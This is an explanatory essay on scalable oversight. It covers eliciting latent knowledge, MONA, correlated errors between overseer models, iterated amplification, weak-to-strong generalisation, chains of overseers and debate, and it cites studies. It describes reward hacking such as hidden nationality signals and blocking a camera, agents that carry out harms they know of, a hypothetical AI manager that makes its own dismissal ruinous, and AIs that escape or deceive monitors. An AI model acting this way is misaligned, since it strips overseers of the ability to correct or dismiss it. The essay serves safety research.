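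Dai then asked whether the overseer only had to understand the model well enough to rule out malign behavior. Christiano held to the higher standard of universality, under which the overseer must know whatever facts the model knows. Dai's lower standard would suit a partial overseer, but it is difficult to apply because whether an action is malign often depends on a fact the overseer lacks, such as what the AI expects a clause in a contract to do.

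Dai also doubted that a good record could justify enough trust. "This process outputs true statements" and "this process outputs true statements just in the cases I can check" predict the same record, and he thought the second might end up almost 50% likely. Christiano asked where the 50% came from and said the second possibility is probably not catastrophic unless the process is actively trying to make the system go wrong.

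Dai's worry applies even if the chance of a bad process is below 50%. If the owner starts out nine to one in favour of a process being honest rather than accurate only where she can check, a thousand correct forecasts don't change those odds. If she relies on twenty such processes, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is accurate only where she can check is 88%. Christiano's reply makes most of those cases harmless, but it doesn't cover a scheming AI.

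### What narrow elicitation can and cannot reveal

Narrow elicitation requires fewer facts than universality does. In the SmartVault example, Christiano and colleagues want people to be able to learn that someone has tampered with the cameras. People don't need to learn how, and the AI may even attribute the strange footage to chance, as long as it doesn't claim that the camera is showing the diamond in the ordinary way.

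The questions that matter are about what caused an appearance of safety. People may look safe on camera because they are safe, or because the camera is pointed at a video of them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that someone secretly replaces at 7:05 with an identical one. It would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even though philosophers could argue about what makes a chair the same chair.

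Another of their examples shows a limit of the method. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced his neurons. Narrow elicitation may report this as randomness, since a person has no better explanation for a 7. If Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", the answer "he learned it at school" would be false, and the method should not give it. The method is therefore meant to expose interference with events that people can explain, but it can miss interference with events they regard as noise.

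Christiano and his two colleagues accept that the method can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons the person doesn't understand. For example, the owner may have no view about why her AI chose one of three equally cheap suppliers. If the choice is the first move in a long plan, narrow elicitation doesn't guarantee her a warning. Christiano and his colleagues leave this problem to a separate defence against manipulation.

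### The human simulator

Truthful answers are hard to get even to the narrow questions, because training may produce an honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, or one that predicts what a person would believe, which they call the *human simulator*.

Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, then picks the category that fits. The human simulator ignores that information and reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage.

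Since the human simulator gains from mistakes in the labels, the labels have to be very accurate. If the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and training another AI to point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people decline to judge doubtful cases. This would reduce the errors, but even with perfect labels the two reporters would score equally well.

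A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a language model under evaluators of differing quality, telling it which standard applies, and then ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The hope is that the model already has the knowledge such an evaluator would reward. But the model could instead learn only to satisfy the best evaluator used in training, and the training data would be consistent with either outcome.

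### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

It is dangerous for an AI to answer people's questions by predicting what they believe, but such predictions can help interpret their feedback. In an early experiment, an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The people rating the videos sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had succeeded. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the reward as feedback on what the evaluator thought had happened. An evaluator who approves because she wrongly believes the hand is holding the ball has still shown that she wants it to hold the ball.

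Their model describes behaviour by its features, such as "the goods arrived". Let λ be the strength of each feature in what the AI actually did, ε the strength the evaluator believes it had, and R how much she likes it. Then:

- true value = sum over features of λ × R
- her feedback = sum over features of ε × R

Suppose the owner cares about two features: whether goods arrive and whether staff overwork. She reads a report, believes the goods arrived and nobody overworked, and gives it +4. After another report, she believes the goods arrived but staff overworked, and she gives it +1. So she values arrival at +4 and overwork at −3. If the goods in the first report never arrived and staff did overwork, the true value was −3, although she scored it +4.

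The inference fails if her beliefs don't vary enough. If she had only seen reports in which the goods arrived and the staff overworked, her +1 would fit the values 4 and −3, but also 0 and 1, which would mean she likes overwork. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the belief model is "complete". It is complete, in particular, when her beliefs about all the observations span every combination of features that can occur.

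The method assumes that someone knows which features she uses, what she believed, and which features the AI's behaviour really had, but elicitation was supposed to provide the last of these. Lang and Forré require only a belief model flexible enough to "cover" the true one, rather than an exact model, and suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. The work is theoretical and has not yet been tested experimentally. The method also can't recover her opinion of something she has no concept of, so it doesn't help with a plan that she would take for noise.

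### A trap built from harmless steps

Competence about the near term may not be enough if an AI can prepare long-run harm through steps that each look harmless. Suppose the company has $10 million in cash, an $8 million loan that is not due for years, and an unused $8 million credit line. The AI manager proposes three changes over five months.

| Week | What the AI does | What the owner sees | If she then dismissed the AI |
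|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves the loan to a lender that can demand full repayment if the company replaces its accounting system, which is the AI | Interest falls by 80,000 a year | She repays 8 million from her cash |
| 9 | Cancels the credit line | A fee of 40,000 a year disappears | She repays 8 million from her cash |
| 20 | Spends 9 million of the cash on machinery | The machines earn more than the bank paid | She owes 8 million, and has 1 million and no credit line |

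Every item on her Monday checklist is still satisfied in week 21. Nobody has threatened her, the wages have gone out, and the AI will stop when she tells it to. But if she dismisses it, the company may go bankrupt. All three changes were necessary to create this risk, though each would have been a sensible saving or investment on its own.

She could have avoided the trap by asking, before she approved the machinery, "If I dismissed you on Friday, could the company pay its debts?" She understands this near-term question, and an honest reporter would have answered no. So a local overseer can catch some long-run plans by asking what its own options would be worth if it used them, but it has to think of the question. And if the lender could demand repayment only from the sixth year, the honest answer about this Friday would be yes. Near-term competence is enough only if every route to disaster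 involves some near-term fact that she understands and asks about while she can still turn back.

*SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents that operate computers on tasks where neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful, but carrying out the instruction is harmful given all the screens together. The shortest path through each task takes 10 to 12 steps, and the last step is irreversible. *SEAM* found that agents can know of such a harm and go ahead anyway, so an owner can't assume that her AI will connect the information for her.

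People miss such harms too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. In a typical case, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file with an innocent name, then asks to send the file to the auditor, a request that looks proper on its own.

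With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing them the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but with the combined consequence written out, and approved 24.2%. That last improvement is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, writing out the consequence made no difference, and the third and fourth groups each approved 7 of 30. This sample is small, but these cases are the closest to the owner's.

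Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records which files derive from which. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor compares each action with a rule that the user has already stated, so it would not help with credit lines, because the owner never thought to make a rule about them.

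### Removing the reason to plan ahead

One could also train the AI so that it gains nothing from a trap. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a method for cases where the overseer can't detect that anything is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so an early step can earn credit for what it makes possible later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. If the owner doesn't see how cancelling a credit line would entrench the AI, the training doesn't reward the AI for entrenching itself.

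Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests and higher on independent ones.
- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor missed it. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
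- **Moving boxes.** A simple agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no cheating in the box task when approval is ideal. It also describes a range of possible designs, from approval that depends only on the overseer's predictions to approval that follows actual outcomes so closely that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

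*RLHS* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It attributes bad feedback to human foresight, which an AI can influence, and shows people simulated consequences before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on outcomes rewards multi-step cheating. The owner's case gives some support to each side. A simulation in which she tries to dismiss the AI would reveal the trap, but an AI rewarded for simulated outcomes would have a reason to make those outcomes look good.

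An AI trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies whose value its overseer can't see, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of their time. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step or rule out goals that the AI acquired elsewhere, so a scheming AI might still build the trap. In the owner's company, each of the three changes would earn approval on its own merits, so she could end up unable to dismiss her AI even if no one had planned it.

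### When the overseer and the AI share blind spots

Another defence relies on the number of mistakes a harmful plan would require. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI that only makes predictions, and whose risk estimates determine which replies a chatbot may send. To harm 100 people gradually, over 100 risky replies each, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If the errors were independent and each had an even chance, the odds against all of them occurring would be about 10^3010 to one. This is a strong argument that an honest predictor would not carry out a long harmful campaign. It is weaker for short plans, such as the owner's trap, which needed only three approvals, and for errors that share a cause, because those are not independent.

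A common cause is likely when the overseer and the AI are similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

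If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, each judge's correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, the more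 capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. These results are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests, so the results don't show what would happen with long business plans.

Later studies mostly agree that more capable models share more errors, but disagree about whether using models from different companies reduces the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had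 an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Taking a vote doesn't solve this. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains more generally that averaging can suppress errors that differ between judges, but not an error they all endorse.

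A weaker overseer can be a useful addition to a strong one because its errors may be more independent than those of a second strong overseer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an openly available one. If two overseers each missed 10% of dangerous plans, 4.8% of the plans would get past both at a correlation of 0.42, but only 1.6% at 0.07. This calculation assumes that the weaker overseer is equally good at spotting danger, which it often won't be. According to the same study, more independent evidence also doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate.

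Copies of a single model are the least useful as a check on one another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model are near-clones, with error correlations close to 1. An audit team made up of copies of the AI manager could split a large investigation, but if one copy makes a mistake inherent to the model, the others will probably make it too.

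## Iterated amplification: building a stronger overseer from a weaker one

If no person is as well informed as the AI manager, the owner can't hire an audit team that is. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training such a team, starting from a person who can answer only easy questions.

### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method for an AI that answers questions. Call the current model M. One round goes like this:

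1. A person takes a question and splits it into subquestions whose answers would help her.
2. Copies of M answer the subquestions.
3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train a new model, M′, to give that answer directly, without any splitting.
5. M′ takes the place of M, and the next round begins.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. In iterated amplification, you keep training M to imitate Amp(M).

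Suppose the owner wants to know whether the company can safely sign the factory contract. She might ask one copy of M whether the company could still pay its wages if sales fell by a third, another whether any clause gives control to somebody else, and another whether she could still dismiss the manager afterwards. She uses their answers to decide. M′ then learns to predict her decision directly from the contract.

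At first M answers at random and is no help, so M′ can learn only the answers the person finds alone. Once M can handle those questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into easy ones, and M′ learns to answer the harder ones too. The person doesn't have time to do this for every training question, so the researchers also train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. This model helps generate the training data in her place.

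Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, compares M to a copy of a person that is slightly less intelligent but runs 10,000 times as fast. Access to such helpers makes the person more competent, and training a model to imitate the assisted person then loses a little of that competence. The method makes progress only if each round adds more competence than it loses.

The result should resemble HCH, the imaginary tree of people who consult one another, because each model adds a layer to the tree. Suppose M₁ imitates the person working alone. M₂ imitates the person with help from M₁, which is like a person consulting several people. M₃ is like a person consulting several people who each consult several more. If everyone asks three subquestions, the nth model imitates a tree of (3ⁿ − 1)/2 people, which is 4 people for M₂, 13 for M₃ and 29,524 for M₁₀.

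The resemblance has limits. Harth points out that an HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play. A trained model can't, because it has to answer quickly and so improves only where it can learn a shortcut. It may also solve a problem differently from the way the person split it up. This makes the method more efficient, but the model may not take the steps that the person could follow.

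### Keeping the helpers honest

Each round has to preserve good intentions as well as competence. If the assisted person answers honestly, M′, the model that imitates her, should be honest too. Training doesn't guarantee this, because M′ might match her on every training question and behave differently elsewhere. To address this risk, *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a version in which Amp(M) also oversees M during training, whenever the model that M is imitating changes. A person with M's help should be a little more capable than M, so the overseer should be able to keep up with the model it oversees.

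Splitting a task among aligned agents can also produce unaligned behaviour. In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano says this can happen in a giant organisation of aligned agents, and gives the example of an assistant that first asks its helpers what the user wants, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The first answer is only a guess. Helpers looking for the behaviour that scores best according to that guess may notice that the user would correct it if she knew about it, and that a correction would lower the score. Hiding the guess from her then looks like part of the best behaviour.

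Christiano would ask instead, "Given that this is my best guess about her values, what should I do?" One sensible answer is to find out more. Similarly, an owner should ask her helpers what ways there are to raise profits and what is good and bad about each, rather than asking for the fastest way. He was unsure whether people could be this careful throughout an entire tree of questions, though it looked feasible to him.

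### How errors accumulate

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, any one of which can spoil it, and each step is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So an overseer built from very reliable parts would be wrong nearly two times in three. One remedy is to have three helpers do each step and go with the majority. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

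0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

Over 100 steps this gives 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. The vote roughly triples the work in each round, but this increase doesn't multiply down the tree, because each round splits questions only once and M has already learned the levels below.

The 97% also depends on the three helpers making independent errors. If they always make the same errors, voting doesn't help and the figure stays at 37%. If all three share half of their errors, it is about 60%. Iterated amplification uses copies of a single model, which share most of their errors. The person would do better to have her helpers approach a step in different ways, or to check an answer by a method that doesn't depend on how they found it.

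### Puzzles, film reviews and novels

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model was given a rule σ that shuffles 64 items and had to find where an item ends up after σ is applied up to 64 times. The program split each problem in half. To apply σ forty times, for example, it had a copy of M work out the result of twenty applications, then of twenty more starting from there. The other four puzzles were to find the shortest route through a network, find the root of a tree, work out the value of a variable from a long list of definitions, and add up the values of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern.

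The model trained by amplification learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed the program to demonstrate how to split questions between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Errors also accumulated in the experiment. Accuracy was slightly lower at each deeper level of splitting, because answering a harder question correctly depends on getting several easier answers right. To catch some of these errors in the route puzzle, the program obtained two candidates for the next step, checked that each was adjacent to the starting point, and kept the one that seemed closer to the goal. But these puzzles split cleanly into easier questions, and the researchers say the results provide no evidence about whether people can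 split up interesting real questions.

The research organisation Ought studied this with human participants. Its *factored cognition* project aimed to find out whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each handled by someone who doesn't know the big picture (Ought, 2018). In a later trial, participants evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time (Ought, 2020). Without splitting, they told true claims from false ones no better than chance. With one or two levels of splitting, they did better than chance and could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones. This is a modest result on short arguments, and Ought lists methodological limitations.

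*Solving math problems by relay* describes an informal experiment in which participants passed programming problems from one person to the next. One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Problems are easy to divide when they have an obvious part like this that can be solved separately.

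Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which were far too long for the model to read at once. They cut each book into passages, had the model summarise each passage, then joined the summaries and had the model summarise those, repeating this until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. Because they only had to read the short text the model was given, each example cost less than a fiftieth as much as it would have if they had read the entire book.

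Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries earned 6 out of 7 more than 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 more than 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any of the individual steps, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

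This happened partly because the people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text directly below it, so they couldn't see when a lower summary had left out something important. Someone who doubted a fact in a summary could trace it back through the tree to the original passage, but they couldn't do this for a fact that was missing. An audit team whose members read only one another's reports would have the same problem.

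### What small pieces leave out

In one of its mistakes, the model summarised a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal because it was given only that passage, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance. Wu and colleagues add that a mystery novel may reveal only at the end which details mattered, and that growing resentment may show only in hints too small for any chapter summary to include. They suggest that a model could learn how to split up a book instead of following a fixed rule, but doubt that this would solve every such problem.

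Dai had made the general objection before this experiment. A skilled translator can't write down everything she knows about a language. She uses much of that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence in context, so a team that translates fragments can't use it. Dai thinks people's sense of how to be helpful, and how to leave someone in control, works the same way. If a request is broken into small enough pieces, nobody can notice that it is ambiguous, and the overseer takes everything too literally.

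Christiano wants the overseer to work with small pieces to protect it from harmful messages. He accepts that it loses some abilities this way, but hopes it can recover them by learning from books, recordings and other people, much as someone with a poor grasp of a language can use a dictionary. Dai replies that if the system has to learn helpfulness from outside, it's unclear why it should do so through amplification instead of ordinary machine learning. Asking outside people also brings back the original difficulty, because they might be manipulated through large questions but can't share all they know in response to small ones.

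They also disagree about how much the loss matters. Dai imagines asking an AI to make money, and the AI secretly hacking into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano regards this as incompetence rather than a failure of corrigibility, and thinks a reasonably capable AI would avoid it. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hacking because it expected Dai to correct it. An AI has to do something active to escape correction in this way, and Christiano thinks such behaviour is much easier to avoid than every possible misunderstanding.

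This answer is reasonable for an AI that is trying to help, but it's less reassuring when the tree of helpers has to oversee an AI that may not be. If the owner had given each of the three changes in the debt trap to a different helper, none of them would have seen the trap.

### Why large organisations fail

Even if the pieces are large enough, someone has to choose them well. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people are optimistic about HCH because they misunderstand why bureaucracies fail. He argues that most people in bureaucracies mean well and that plenty of information reaches the top. Bureaucracies fail, in his view, because good ways of dividing a problem are scarce and people are bad at finding new ones.

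Wentworth also argues that some judgements can't be delegated. If the owner can't distinguish a good metallurgist from an impressive fraud, she probably can't tell which of her advisers could either, and a thousand copies of herself wouldn't help. The helpers also can't correct a question that fails to express what she wanted. He says that a manager in a software company may explain the whole problem at length and still get a solution to a different one.

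One reply is that HCH doesn't have to be efficient. It could give an unaltered question to many separate groups, have other groups criticise their work, and spend 99% of its effort on checking. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei add that copies of a model are easier to organise than people, because the copies can work one after another and have no careers or politics to worry about. The copies also only need to do slightly better together than one copy does alone. Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, also doubts that Wentworth can learn much about it from real institutions, where people have different interests and compete for credit.

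Wentworth answers that he has seen the same trouble in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Checking also requires someone to know what to check for. An owner who watches her helpers work can't tell that they have overlooked an important question unless she already knows what it is.

### A team of copies

Researchers can now test part of this disagreement with AI teams, because every member can be a copy of the same model with the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a manager divided a programming task into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

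One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating 27 and discharging the rest costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals. The agents had to choose between staying within the budget and treating enough of the patients with sepsis.

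Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for one agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only 1 to 5 points with the two weaker models. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models.

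Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often, and some saw the harm but treated it as outside their assignment. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

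Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better and raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious rather than more responsible. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the only change that reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents.

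These results support Wentworth on one point, since the teams failed even though they had no rival interests or office politics. They also suggest that his problem is sometimes easy to fix, but the fix was to let one agent see the whole task, which factored cognition tries to avoid. This works for a small program that one agent can test from end to end. If the project is too large for any overseer to grasp, no overseer can do this, and a model trained to imitate the team's output would learn the team's neglect along with its skill.

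### Students that outperform their teachers

Another approach leaves the overseer weak and hopes that the AI will learn what she meant rather than what she said. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model as the teacher of a much larger one. They trained the teacher on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They then measured how much of the difference the student had made up:

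share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap, probably because the large model already knows a lot about the subject and the teacher only has to show it which task to do. Results were worse on chess puzzles when the teacher was very weak. They were worst on the task closest to an overseer's job, predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

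The students also gradually learned some of their teachers' mistakes, so many did better partway through training than at the end. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. For the largest student and the smallest teacher, this raised the share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method is an odd choice for an AI one doesn't trust, because it strengthens whatever the AI already believes about the task.

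Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas no text shows superhuman judgement. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. In that case the student would become the human simulator, the reporter that tells people what they would have believed anyway.

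Later work has refined the method without removing this worry. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak teachers and reports that this produces better students, including on questions unlike those in training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's performance. These limits imply that the teacher must be fairly accurate, that its confidence must match its accuracy, and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

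### Chains of overseers

A very weak teacher could also train a slightly stronger model, which trains a stronger one, and so on. When Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between teacher and student, results improved substantially on chess puzzles, only a little on language questions, and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate when such a chain is worth having. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's score in the game is G and the AI's is H, then

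chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, served as estimates of general ability. Up to 14 models then played each side of four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a narrator decides what happens.

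| Game | What happened with more capable models | Overseer's success when the AI is 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Attackers improved much faster than inspectors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improved, the escaping AI hardly did | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates for the best possible chain of overseers, and they fall further as the gap widens. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, the more capable attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they weren't better at disguising their faults.

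Adding steps to a chain makes each contest more even, but the overseer has to win all of them. Suppose that general ability carries over to the game point for point, that an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally able AI, and that the AI to be overseen is 1,000 points more able. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind. With five steps, each overseer faces an AI only 200 points more able, so it is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time. Its chance of winning all five is 0.91⁵, or about 62%. The formula of Engels and colleagues gives these results for other chains:

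| Steps in the chain | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 44% |

Six steps are best here. Beyond that, the risk of losing an extra contest outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game favours the AI at equal ability, adding steps lowers the chance of success. When the overseer has a 100-point disadvantage and the gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 5% of the time and two steps only 2%. In three of the four games (Mafia, Debate and Wargames), the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for large gaps.

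The models in these games were much weaker than those of late 2026, and they misbehaved because they were instructed to. The calculation also assumes that an AI becomes a trustworthy overseer once the previous overseer has beaten it in the game, and a scheming AI would try to exploit that assumption. Engels and colleagues add that the steps in a real chain may depend on one another, which could make the chain better or worse.

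If each new generation of AI needs its own chain and one failure means losing control for good, even a small chance of failure per chain adds up while people deliberate. Engels and colleagues express this risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. With one chain a year and a 1% chance of failure each time, the half-life is about 69 years. With the 38% chance of failure in the six-step example, it is less than a year and a half.

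## Debate: letting a weaker judge decide between stronger AIs

A chain of overseers fails if any one of them misses something its AI is hiding. Debate rewards a second, equally capable AI for pointing such things out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a game between AIs in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses. Developers train the AIs against copies of themselves, so each learns to do whatever wins. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

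Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures, because each debater makes the argument most likely to win. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where a beginner can't judge a professional's move but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out.

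The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Unlike lawyers, the debaters aren't assigned sides, so both can argue for the same answer if it is true. A debater can also win by admitting ignorance if it can show that its ignorance is justified.

### A million steps in twenty rounds

Suppose the AI manager, Alice, reports that the company ended the year with $4 million in the bank after 1,048,576 transactions. Another AI, Bob, says the figure is false. The owner can check one transaction but not a million, so she asks Alice for the balance after half of them. If Bob accepts that figure, the error must be in the second half. If he disputes it, the error is in the first half. Alice then has to state the balance at the middle of that half.

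The disputed stretch shrinks to 524,288 transactions after one round, 1,024 after ten and 1 after twenty. By then Alice might claim that the account held $812,400, that the company paid a supplier $900, and that the account then held $811,900. The owner looks at the invoice, does the subtraction and sees that Alice is wrong.

If the closing balance is false, at least one transaction must turn a true balance into a false one, and Bob can lead the owner to it. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every transaction Bob could pick will check out, and he will lose. If only one transaction were false, an owner who instead checked 20 at random would have about a 1 in 52,000 chance of finding it.

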